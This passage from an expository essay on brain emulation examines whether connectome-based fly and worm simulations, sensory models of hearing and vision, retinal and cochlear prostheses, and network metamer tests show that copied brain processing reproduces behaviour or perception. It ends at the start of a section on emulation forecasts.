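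Worms don't push cups, so the result can't be evidence that the model behaves like a worm. It could still mean that the worm's wiring filters out visual noise well, but Qian and colleagues didn't test the same detailed neurons with shuffled connections. Slow-responding neurons tend to average out rapid noise however they are connected, which might explain some of the advantage. The decoder also received some image information that bypassed the worm circuit.

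### The fly that Eon Systems announced as an upload

In early March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Millions of people saw the posts.

On 10 March, Eon Systems published an account of how its simulated fly works. The fly's brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, which uses the same constants for every neuron. Philip Shiu now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan of a fly. The program calculates 15 milliseconds of brain activity, then 15 milliseconds of movement, and repeats. Eon notes that this cycle may be too slow for some behaviours.

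The brain model controls the body through a small set of neurons that the company chose by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, a group of antennal neurons starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and circuits in its nerve cord turn their signals into coordinated steps. Eon's model has no nerve cord, so separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, move the legs.

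Eon added Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model of the fly's visual system and fed its activity into the brain model. The company called this activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. But in the video, the lights flickering across a picture of the brain show the visual model's activity, so many viewers probably thought they were watching the activity that moved the fly.

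Eon acknowledges other limits. The company chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and describes such choices as "somewhat arbitrary". The model has no hunger, hormones or learning. Eon writes that the simulated fly doesn't yet prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour. It defends its approach by comparing the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict what the car will do without simulating the engine. This is true of a car, but a constant signal to the descending neurons could also make the body walk smoothly, so smooth walking alone doesn't show that the simulated brain works like a fly's.

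The critics' main complaint was much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that a body with built-in walking controllers hides the brain model's mistakes, because the controllers turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a proper step. A random signal or another animal's brain could therefore make the body move like a fly. The virtual world may also be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at any moment, so no one could tell whether the brain model is choosing anything. The foundation wants tests of what happens inside the model, such as whether its compass neurons behave like a fly's.

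*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the simulated brain with three rules that tell the fly to groom if it is dusty, feed if it tastes sugar, and otherwise walk. The resulting video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had already filmed their virtual fly doing a similar task without a connectome.

Srinivas Turaga, who helped to build the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* (2026) that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that nobody could tell whether Eon's network was more accurate than a random one, because the company hadn't published the specifics. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist with a strict definition of uploading, also objected publicly. One of Eon's founders, who now advises the company, replied that Hayworth was judging a one-line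 post as if it were a scientific paper, but accepted that the fly was only a "partial upload".

Andregg's defence was that there are levels of uploading. But if a model counts as a partial upload because it contains some real wiring, then the unembodied model of 2024 was already one, and so are many others. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

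The founder also made a better argument. If simple models built from connectomes had produced nothing like an animal's behaviour, that would have suggested that the maps lack something essential. The models do produce some of it, which is weak evidence that brains may be fairly easy to simulate. This seems right, but the evidence comes from the earlier experiments in which the brain model predicted the effects of switching neurons on and off. Adding a body that walks by itself doesn't strengthen it.

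Turaga's random network would probably make this fly walk, since walking needs only a signal to one controller, but it might well not make the fly eat at the right time. The wiring may matter for eating, since sugar almost never activated MN9 in Shiu and colleagues' shuffled models, though that comparison favoured the real wiring. But the three rules would produce the same behaviour, and a task that three rules can handle is too easy to test a model of 127,400 neurons.

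### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a deliberately absurd model that connects a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to the simulated body of a fly.

The fly's body has 148 sensors, which measure the angles of its legs and body and how these are changing. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, ignoring what each neuron normally detects, such as touch or chemicals. A decoder then compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converted these into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. They trained only the decoder, leaving the random connections and the worm's synapses untrained. They used deep reinforcement learning, a method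 in which a network tries out actions and is adjusted to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the joint movements matched those of real walking flies.

The simulated body walked convincingly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs, and a worm has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. The worm's neurons fired in regular cycles because the moving legs sent them rhythmic signals. Like the sine waves in the example above, these cycles gave the decoder a rhythm to use. Brunton and colleagues concluded that such a model can imitate behaviour very well and still be biologically meaningless.

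The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews. The reviewers agreed with the warning but found the experiment incomplete. Their most important objection was that it lacked a control. Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's connectome equally well, but they didn't test this. One reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome and a simple dynamical system in turn, retraining the decoder each time. Without these comparisons, the paper shows that a simulated body can walk correctly with the wrong brain, but not that the wiring makes no difference.

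Two reviewers also doubted that the model was as meaningless as its makers claimed. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the decoder might have been using a real rhythm generator in the worm's wiring. If so, walking would be an unusually easy case, and the same method might fail for steering by sight or keeping track of a direction.

The third reviewer asked how the researchers could have told from the trained model whether it meant anything if they had put a fly's connectome in the middle and connected the senses correctly. Brunton and colleagues knew their model was wrong only because they had built it to be wrong. The reviewer also worried that readers would mistakenly dismiss all embodied models. *The embodied brain* describes simZFish, a simulated zebrafish larva. Its makers changed parts of its controller in ways that would be impossible in a living fish, to see how the body and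 the neurons together produce a behaviour. They then built a robot to check their findings.

### Comparing the real connectome with other networks

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the comparisons that the sphinx lacked. Its model, FlyGM, passes signals between about 140,000 units along the connections of a real fly's brain. Training left those connections fixed but adjusted nearly everything else: an encoder, a decoder, a shared rule for updating each neuron's state, and a set of numbers for each neuron that stands in for its unmeasured properties. FlyGM first learned to copy an ordinary network that could already control the fly's simulated body, then improved by reinforcement learning.

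They put three other networks through the same training. The first had the fly's connections shuffled, but each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs. The second had the same number of neurons and connections, with the connections placed completely at random. The third was a multilayer perceptron, a standard network with no fly wiring. The table shows the average difference between the fly's orientation and its target when it walked at 3 cm a second. The sharp turn was slightly more than one full circle a second.

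| Network | Error walking straight | Error in a sharp turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 5.9° | 11.0° |
| Real wiring, all connections equal, no trained numbers for each neuron | 6.6° | 13.2° |
| Shuffled wiring | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.2° | 13.9° |
| Random wiring | 11.3° | 125.4° |

The first row can't be compared fairly with the shuffled and random networks, because all the connections in those networks had the same strength. The second row is a fairer comparison, and there the real wiring still produced about a fifth to a quarter less error than the shuffled wiring. Jin and colleagues conclude that the specific wiring drives stable, accurate movement. In the sharp turn, though, the results for the third row and the shuffled network are too close to distinguish, given how much they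 varied between runs.

These results are evidence against the idea that any network will do equally well, at least for turning. But the random network could still walk straight, though less accurately. The ordinary network that all the others learned from had the same four layers of 512 units as the multilayer perceptron, so a network of that kind can control the body. The multilayer perceptron's higher error in the table reflects how well it learned in this particular training, and FlyGM's lower error partly does too.

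The results also don't show that FlyGM works like a fly. Its encoder sends the same summary of everything the body senses to every sensory neuron, so cells that normally detect light also receive leg angles. The model treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues got much better predictions by treating it as inhibitory. It also has no nerve cord, and its decoder converts the brain's outputs directly into movements.

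The connectome may help because it preserves the general organisation of a fly's brain, which has separate left and right halves and many distinct regions. Shuffling all the connections mixes these together. Jin and colleagues didn't test a network with the same halves and regions but random connections within them, which might have learned just as well.

### Flies that play video games

After Google presented the male fly's connectome in early September 2026, programmers used it for much stranger tasks. They first had a simulated fly play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, and others had it solve a Rubik's Cube or trade bitcoin. According to Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), Mark Unthank, who described the general aim as finding "the dumbest thing we can make it do", got a simulated fly to parallel park a car after hundreds of failed attempts.

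Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) describes how Alex Wormuth connected the fly to *Doom*. A program uses the brightness and colour of each frame to stimulate 3,335 neurons that detect contrast and 811 that detect colour. It then translates the network's activity into turning, moving forward and shooting. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the fly will learn to avoid damage. After thousands of rounds, the fly still couldn't survive. Wormuth told Business Standard that it had killed an enemy, but he didn't think it had learned that it needed to. In *Super Mario 64*, the fly kept jumping and running into a wall.

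The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind the demonstrations. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he reports that most of those whose code he could get don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. One widely shared video showed a fly playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its maker said the system was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. The system made little use of what it saw, so it had more or less memorised the song. Other programmers trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome, or used training that ran through the connectome itself. Mineault writes that in those cases "the connectome is beside the point".

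Mineault still enjoyed the demonstrations and thinks some real science may come out of them. The failures may be more informative than the successes. It would have been remarkable if the *Doom* player had learned through its simulated dopamine neurons, but anyone can see that it didn't. The *Beat Saber* video looked impressive, but viewers couldn't tell from it that the player would fail on a new song.

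### Controls that would make behaviour informative

Trained decoders make it hard to compare a real connectome with a shuffled one. If researchers train a decoder on the real wiring and then shuffle the connections, the model will fail simply because the decoder no longer fits. If they train a new decoder for each version, a powerful one may compensate for the wrong wiring. One way to avoid both problems is to use no trained decoder and take each muscle's commands from the motor neurons that control it in the animal.

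*How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took this approach, though without a body. It simulated the leg-control circuits, of about 10,000 neurons each, from the nerve cords of two male flies. The researchers drove the circuits through DNg100, the neurons that make even headless flies walk, and did not train the networks. They adjusted only three settings, each applied to the whole network, and ran the same search through 132 combinations for every network, real or rewired. There were six kinds of rewired network, some of which kept the number of connections within and between the circuits for different legs, or within and between groups of related neurons. FlyGM lacked controls of this sort.

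Guan and colleagues measured two things. One was how rhythmic the motor neurons were. The other was how well opposing muscles took turns, which they scored as

S = the average over 20 pairs of muscle groups of −correlation(e, f)

where e and f are the activity of the neurons that extend and flex a joint. A pair that alternates perfectly scores 1, a pair that acts together scores −1, and a pair in which either group is barely active counts as 0.

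Rhythm was easy to produce. For one fly, 9 of 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real one, and for the other, 14 of 30 were. But the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17 for alternation, while the best rewired ones scored only about 0.15 and 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group through another cell, and neurons that inhibit one group tend to free the opposing group from inhibition. When Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between opposing groups, the alternation score fell below zero, whereas swapping them within a group preserved at least 81 percent of the score.

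This helps to explain the sphinx. A worm's wiring could supply a rhythm, as many networks can, and the decoder supplied the alternation between muscles, which depends on specific connections in a fly. A test of walking should therefore measure coordination, and the model should have to produce it without help from a decoder.

A feature that depends on the wiring may still be incorrect. Guan and colleagues haven't yet compared the timing of their model's muscles with recordings from walking flies. In earlier, shorter simulations, treating glutamate as excitatory removed the real wiring's advantage over the rewired networks most like it. In a real fly, signals from the legs also help coordinate the muscles, so a model that alternates well by itself might behave differently once it has a body.

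Researchers can also take experiments done on living animals and repeat them in the embodied model. Pugliese and colleagues predict that silencing the neurons E1 or E2 in the nerve cord will stop the rhythm of the legs. If living flies confirm this, silencing the same neurons in a good embodied model should stop the rhythm too. The experiment can't be run on Eon's fly or the sphinx, because neither has an E1. Testing behaviours that played no part in training could also catch models that rely on their decoders. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an automated analysis that found more than 100 distinct behavioural states in flies, so there are many to choose from.

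Behaviour could help to test whether a model copies an individual. Genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and each keeps its preference for days. Researchers could film a fly, map its brain, and see whether the model turns the same way. They would need to fix the decoder before learning the fly's preference, so that they couldn't tune it to match. They would also have to map several brains, because chance alone would produce a match half the time with one fly, but five matches in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

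## Whether copying sensory processing reproduces perception

Researchers can compare a model of human hearing or vision with what people report hearing or seeing, which they can't do with a model of a fly's vision. In the 2000s, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used such comparisons to argue that scientists could copy the whole brain one region at a time.

### Kurzweil's argument from hearing

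Kurzweil's main example was a computer model of the hearing pathway by the engineer Lloyd Watts. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said that the model covered about fifteen regions and that Watts had given it psychoacoustic tests, which measure how people's judgments of sounds depend on their physical properties. He called the results "very similar" to those for human hearing. Kurzweil (2006) added that a simulation of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, performed like people on tests of skill learning. He accepted that these results didn't prove the models perfect. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he went further, saying that models of several dozen regions match the human brain very closely.

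Kurzweil's argument can be made stronger. Watts's model copies how each region transforms sound, without copying every neuron. If a copied region turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the original, every later region receives the same signals as before. Someone could then replace all the regions in turn without changing how the brain behaves. Sensory regions come first only because scientists know most about them.

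This reasoning is sound if the outputs are the same for every input the region might receive. A psychoacoustic test can't establish that they are, because it covers only a few inputs and usually measures only the final judgment.

Kurzweil also expected the rest of the brain to be manageable, because the human genome, when compressed, contains only 30 to 100 million bytes. He reasoned that the brain's design must therefore be far simpler than the brain looks, and compared it to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture generated by a formula six letters long. But it's much harder to work out the formula from the picture than to draw the picture from the formula, and brain modellers face the harder problem because they start with the brain and try to infer its design. As Kurzweil acknowledged, an adult's brain also contains what the person has learned, which isn't in the genome.

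### What Watts built and tested

In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (2007), Watts describes how he built models of parts of the hearing pathway from 1998 to 2002, with help from eight leading neuroscientists, and checked them with the people who had done the original research. The early demonstrations showed the response of the cochlea (the organ in the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies), the differences between the two ears that help people locate a sound, and the pitches of several sounds at once. He reports no scores from human listeners to compare with the model's.

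In 2002, Kurzweil gave one example of a similar result, which was that the model could pick out a voice coming from a particular place. People can do this too, but two systems can share an ability and work very differently. It would be stronger evidence of similarity if the model and people failed at the same point, for example if the same amount of noise drowned out the voice for both. *Evaluation of a Physiologically Based Auditory Model Using Psychophysical Data* (1989) describes a comparison of this kind. Researchers used a model of the ear to calculate which tones of different frequencies should sound equally loud, then compared the resulting curves with ones that others had measured in people in 1933 and 1956.

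Kurzweil also made the model sound more complete than it was. In a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, he described it as a simulation of more than a dozen regions of the auditory cortex. According to Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, modellers by 2003 could simulate only processing in the cochlea and the brainstem, one process at a time. Sound signals pass through both before they reach the cortex.

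The cerebellum simulation, by Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues, had just over 10,000 neurons. After the modellers tuned a number of parameters, it learned the very simple skill of blinking at a tone that signals a puff of air to the eye, much as people and animals do. Removing parts of the simulation had effects like those of similar damage in rabbits, which is better evidence that it works like a real cerebellum than the learning itself.

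Kevin Shapiro, whose review of Kurzweil's book had prompted the letter, replied that brain models had only confirmed that existing theories were plausible and had revealed nothing radically new. This is a reasonable complaint about the models' scientific value, but a copy doesn't have to reveal anything new to work. The more serious problem for Kurzweil is that he mentioned so few tests and described them so loosely.

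Watts's company later made noise suppression for mobile phones. The product differed from the brain where it had to, for example in turning its processed signals back into sound. Watts had thought that a realistic model of the whole hearing pathway might be finished between 2015 and 2020. In 2012 he reported progress but wrote that much remained to be discovered.

### Predicting what the retina sends to the brain

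The retina offers a much more direct test, because experimenters can keep one alive in a dish, project images onto it and record the signals it would have sent to the brain. In a human eye, about 100 million light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve.

The simplest common model of a ganglion cell is called linear–nonlinear:

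r = φ(the sum over all points of K × x)

Here x is how much brighter or darker than average each point of the image has recently been, and K is the weight the cell gives to that point. The function φ converts the weighted sum into a firing rate, r, which can't be negative.

Suppose a model of a ganglion cell multiplies the change in brightness in each half of a small patch by 0.5 and adds the results. If both halves brighten by 1, the total is 1 and the model predicts that the cell fires. If one half brightens by 1 and the other darkens by 1, the total is 0 and the model predicts no change. Many real ganglion cells respond strongly to this second pattern. They collect signals from smaller units that pass on brightening but not darkening, so the dark half can't cancel the bright one. If the model included these units, its total for the second pattern would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5.

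A network with several layers can learn rules like this. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) recorded ganglion cells of tiger salamanders while showing the retina natural images that jittered to mimic eye movements. They trained a three-layer network to predict the responses. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as the variability of the cells' responses allowed, and much closer to this noise ceiling than those of the model of mouse visual cortex described earlier. The network had about 150,000 parameters and the linear–nonlinear model about 4,000, yet the network did better with 25 minutes of training data than the simpler model did with 60. When trained only on random flicker, the network also predicted responses to natural scenes better than the simpler model did.

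The detail a model needs depends on the cell type. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, recorded from the retinas of marmosets, a type of small monkey. They added one term to the linear–nonlinear model for how much the brightness varies within the cell's patch of the image. With a naturalistic film, this raised the model's average correlation with the real responses by 32 percent for a group of large cells and by 5 or 6 percent for parasol cells. The term made no difference for midget cells, which have the smallest patches.

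Sridhar and colleagues also fitted a model with separate small units, which is closer to the retina's anatomy. It predicted responses to flickering checkerboards less accurately than the model with the single extra term, probably because it needed more data than they had. Anyone choosing between the two by prediction score alone would have picked the less realistic one.

A network can also predict a response correctly but mislead researchers about its cause. If flashes come at regular intervals and one is missing, some ganglion cells fire at about the time it was due. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, describe a network that reproduced this response. The researchers who built it inferred that the response came from several kinds of excitatory cell with different timing, all connecting to the same ganglion cell. Later work showed that the key component was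 an inhibitory cell whose synapses weaken with use. The mistake wouldn't affect the next region as long as the network's output stayed correct, but the output could be wrong if a drug blocked inhibition.

### What retinal prostheses have achieved

In 2012, Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath tested whether an animal could use a copy of the retina's code. They used mice that had lost their light-sensitive cells and whose ganglion cells made a light-sensitive protein. A processor turned images into pulses of light that made the ganglion cells fire roughly as they would in a healthy eye. The mice could then follow moving stripes with their eyes, which they couldn't do when the researchers projected the stripes onto the same cells without converting them into the code.

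So the code matters, and the rest of a mouse's brain can use an artificial version of it. However, following stripes is largely a reflex, so it is weak evidence of how well the mice could see. Nirenberg's company, Bionic Sight, began testing the approach in people, and in 2021 it announced that its first four patients could detect light and motion.

The best results in people so far come from an implant that stimulates surviving cells in the retina and leaves much of the processing to them, rather than copying the retina's code. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported a trial of this implant, PRIMA, a chip 2 mm across with only 378 pixels. Surgeons place it under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 patients who completed a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart when using the system, which includes a camera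 and can magnify the image.

Researchers can also work backwards from spikes to images. *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* describes reconstructing natural images from the recorded spikes of primate ganglion cells, using a model of the cells and knowledge of what natural images are usually like. The reconstructions show that the spikes carry a lot of information about the scene, but they can't show what an animal sees, because a computer processes the spikes in place of the brain.

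### Implants that rely on a living brain

Cochlear implants are the most successful replacement for an early stage of sensory processing. In a healthy ear, about 3,500 hair cells turn vibration into signals in about 30,000 nerve fibres. An implant bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the nerve fibres with around 12 to 22 electrodes. Its processor divides sound into frequency bands, tracks the loudness of each band, and sends pulses of matching strength to the electrodes. It discards most of the finer detail in the sound.

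This is a crude copy of the cochlea, yet many people with implants can follow a conversation by telephone. A 1995 experiment on people with normal hearing helps to explain why. Robert Shannon and colleagues replaced speech with a few bands of noise, each of which rose and fell in loudness with the matching frequency band of the speech. Listeners could recognise most of the speech with only three bands.

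How well people understand speech through a cochlear implant depends heavily on the brain. People who lost their hearing as adults often understand more speech after several months with an implant than in the first few weeks. People who were born deaf and receive their first implant as adults usually understand much less, although the device is the same. Most users still have difficulty with melodies because implants convey pitch poorly.

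A working implant therefore shows how much distortion a living brain can tolerate. It doesn't show that the processor hears anything. A real brain makes up for the model ear's mistakes, much as the simulated body could hide the brain model's mistakes in Eon's fly.

This matters for Kurzweil's plan to copy every region, because no living brain would be left to make up for errors. If a signal passed through ten copied regions and each preserved 90 percent of the relevant information it received, only about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power) would get through. Copies that could adapt to one another might do better, but then the modeller would also have to copy how the brain learns.

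### Networks trained to hear and see

Researchers can train a network on hearing or vision tasks, instead of copying each brain region, and then check whether it resembles people. In 2018, Alexander Kell, Josh McDermott and colleagues trained a network to recognise words and kinds of music in background noise. It made more errors in much the same kinds of noise as human listeners did. They then compared its internal activity with functional MRI scans of people listening to everyday sounds. R&D World reported that the network's middle stages best matched the primary auditory cortex, and later stages best matched regions beyond it. The network wasn't trained on brain recordings, so the match didn't come from fitting it to them. A later comparison of 23 hearing networks, described in Freethink's *Deep neural networks show promise as models of human hearing*, also found that their internal activity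 tended to resemble the brain's.

McDermott's laboratory has also run the kind of psychoacoustic test that Kurzweil had in mind. When a sound reaches a listener directly and then again as an echo, the listener usually hears it as coming from the direction of the first arrival. This is called the precedence effect, and McDermott (2021) presented a network trained to locate sounds that also showed it. Another network, trained to judge pitch, produced broadly human results in a series of classic experiments in which researchers shift or mistune some of the frequencies in a tone.

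In 2024, Mark Saddler and McDermott took this further by changing one part of their networks at a time. Fibres in the auditory nerve fire in step with the sound wave, to within less than a millisecond, and researchers disagree about how much this precision matters to hearing. Saddler and McDermott trained networks on simulated nerve signals with different degrees of precision. The networks with precise timing located sounds and recognised speech more like humans do, but the precision they needed varied with the task. This is much better evidence than a single match, because it shows that comparing networks with people can distinguish a more accurate model of the ear from a less accurate one.

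These experiments support Kurzweil's claim about psychoacoustic tests better than anything he cited, at least for the judgments they cover.

The best-known benchmark for vision is Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018. According to *IRIS* (2026), it measures how well a network's activity predicts the responses of neurons in monkeys and other primates, and how closely its errors on individual images match people's. To predict responses in a brain area, researchers pick the stage of the network that best suits the area, fit a formula that predicts the neurons' responses from that stage's activity, and test it on held-out data. The formula has some of the same weakness as the trained decoders in embodied models, since it can use whatever activity helps it predict the responses and ignore the rest.

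*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) compares neural networks with people's brain activity over time, using EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. It finds that two common designs, convolutional networks and transformers, match the brain about equally well in their early layers. In deeper layers, transformers match it more closely, possibly because convolutional networks compress the image more and more as they approach a final label.

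A network can also show the McGurk effect, an illusion in which someone who hears one syllable while watching a face pronounce another often perceives a third. In *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the effect in a network that recognises speech from sound and video.

### Images and sounds that only the network recognises

Two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but a system responds to them identically. On a screen, a mixture of red and green light can look like pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the three types of colour-sensitive cell in the eye, so no later stage of vision can tell them apart. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* explains that later stages can also have their own metamers because they discard more information.

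Networks have metamers as well. If one stage of a network keeps only the sum of two pixels, then an image with the values 3 and 1 and an image with the values 0 and 4 both become 4, and everything after that stage treats them as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this to find out whether networks ignore the same differences as people. Their method has five steps:

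1. Show the network a natural image, x₀, and record the activity at one stage, f(x₀).
2. Start with an image of random noise, x, and measure how far its activity, f(x), is from the original's: D = ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖f(x₀)‖.
3. Calculate how each pixel affects D, change the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeat until D is very small. The network itself stays fixed.
4. Check that the two activities match far better than those of two random natural images, and that the network gives both images the same label.
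5. Show the new image to people and ask them what it is.

If a network has copied human recognition, people should recognise its metamers, even if they can see that the images are odd.

Feather and colleagues tested ten vision networks. Five had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on Brain-Score's neural benchmark. People chose between 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. They could recognise metamers from the early stages, but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as well as the original images.

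Hearing networks had the same problem. Listeners had to identify a word from a list of 793, so a random guess would be right about 0.13 percent of the time. Metamers from later network stages sounded like noise, and listeners' accuracy fell sharply with them.

Feather and colleagues tried to make the metamers easier to recognise by changing how the networks were trained. Training without labels didn't help at the final stages, nor did training networks to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly classify images altered slightly to fool it, did help, though training on random alterations of the same size didn't. People still recognised metamers from the late stages of adversarially trained networks less well than natural images.

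The test also gave different information from the brain comparisons. Across 26 vision networks, Brain-Score results had no statistically significant relationship with how well people recognised the metamers. Across 17 hearing networks, recognition had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the networks predicted activity in the whole auditory cortex. A network can therefore be among the best at predicting brain responses to natural images and still classify an image that looks like noise to people as a dog.

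This is possible because the features a network uses and the features people use tend to occur together in natural images. A metamer matches a natural image in the features the network uses but can differ from it in the features people use.

Most metamers were also unrecognisable to other networks, so each network seems to have its own quirks. People might have personal quirks too, which would make the comparison less damning. Nobody can check this in the same way, because making metamers for a brain would require access to all its responses. Feather and colleagues point out that some changes to the networks removed many of the quirks, so a system can recognise things without having so many. This is a fair reply, though it doesn't rule out some quirks in people.

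Two follow-ups concern these quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes images that match the late stages of several networks. These images can be natural-looking and recognisable, whereas images matched to one network are not. Matching several networks rules out images that depend on the quirks of any one of them. But the recognition score came from comparing classification labels, not from asking people. *MAME* instead uses people's responses to guide the search, which could help researchers learn what people themselves ignore.

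A network that fails the test cannot be a full account of human recognition, but passing is weak evidence that it is one. A program that output every image unchanged would recognise nothing and still pass, because its only metamer for an image would be the image itself.

None of these networks contains a person's wiring, so their failure doesn't show that an emulation would fail. But the builders of an emulation could use the same kind of test, by generating metamers from a copied part of someone's visual cortex and showing them to that person.

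### The dispute over what good predictions show

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected to ranking models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. A photograph of an elephant, for example, shows both its shape and its wrinkled skin. A network that identifies elephants by their skin could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape, because the two nearly always appear together. Other researchers had already separated them by giving a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. People mostly called it a cat, while standard networks mostly classified it as an elephant.

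Bowers and colleagues wanted modellers to rely on experiments like this one, in which researchers change one feature at a time to test a hypothesis. They argued that networks, despite their high scores, explained very few of the results psychologists had obtained this way.

The journal published many replies. James DiCarlo, Schrimpf and colleagues complained that the critics had offered no better model. They defended shared scoreboards and described plans to add more comparisons with human behaviour to Brain-Score. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so one network's failure doesn't refute the whole approach. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos thought that both the enthusiasm and the pessimism were exaggerated, since networks were improving quickly. They also thought that a good model should explain as well as predict.

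Golan and colleagues are right that one network's failure doesn't discredit all networks, and the improvement from adversarial training supports them. But Bowers and colleagues have the stronger argument about what a high score proves, and the metamer results, which came from a controlled experiment, support it. Adding such experiments to a scoreboard will help only if people look at each result separately. A network that scored 0.6 on nine tests and 0 on a tenth would average 0.54, even though the zero might be the most important result.

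### Responses, judgments, illusions and experience

Someone who claims to have copied a person's perception could mean any of four things.

| What the copy shares with the person | Tests that can detect it | What could still be different |
|---|---|---|
| Neural responses | Predicting held-out recordings from the retina or cortex | The mechanism, and responses to other kinds of stimulus |
| Judgments | Recognising words and objects, judging pitch or direction | The features that the judgments depend on |
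| Errors and illusions | Comparing errors image by image, the precedence and McGurk effects, metamers | The mechanism behind the errors |
| Experience | None | |

A copy of sensory processing can match one aspect of perception without matching the others. A model of the retina can predict spikes almost perfectly but can't name anything in the picture. A network can give most objects the same names people do while relying on texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape.

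A shared illusion is usually better evidence than a shared success that a network works like the brain, because researchers don't train networks to have illusions. But some illusions follow from doing a task well. Lip movements are normally a good guide to what a speaker is saying, so any system that combines sight and sound sensibly might get the McGurk syllables wrong. In that case, the illusion shows only that the network and the brain have learned to solve the same problem, perhaps in different ways.

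Experience is harder to test, even with a perfect emulation of a whole brain. The emulation would say a trumpet sounds bright if the original person would have said so, because it copies the causes of the person's speech. Someone who thinks the emulation feels nothing would predict the same words. The computer scientist David Gelernter argued similarly, in his own letter about Kurzweil's book, that a computer can simulate the structure of a brick but nobody can build a house with the simulation, and that consciousness might likewise depend on the material of the brain.

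A simulated calculator really does add numbers, although a simulated brick is not a brick. Many philosophers think that hearing is more like addition in this respect. If experience depends only on how a system processes information, a good enough emulation of a brain would have experiences.

David Chalmers argued for this view in 1995 with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that colours look vivid. If their experience were fading, they would be badly wrong about it while otherwise thinking clearly, and Chalmers found that hard to believe. Cochlear implants don't test the argument, because they respond very differently from the cells they replace, and people who could once hear notice the difference.

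Chalmers's argument relies on a judgment about what is plausible, and some theories of consciousness reject its conclusion. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, so an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would have almost no consciousness. Chalmers and supporters of the theory would predict the same behaviour from the emulation, so no behavioural test could show which of them is right.

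## What the limits of testing imply for brain-emulation forecasts

Since the 1990s, Kurzweil and others have predicted when computers would match the human brain. Most of the early dates came from estimates of computing power, and those estimates have held up fairly well. But nobody has yet produced a convincing emulation of even a worm, so computing power has been a poor guide to when emulation will arrive.

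### How the early forecasts turned out

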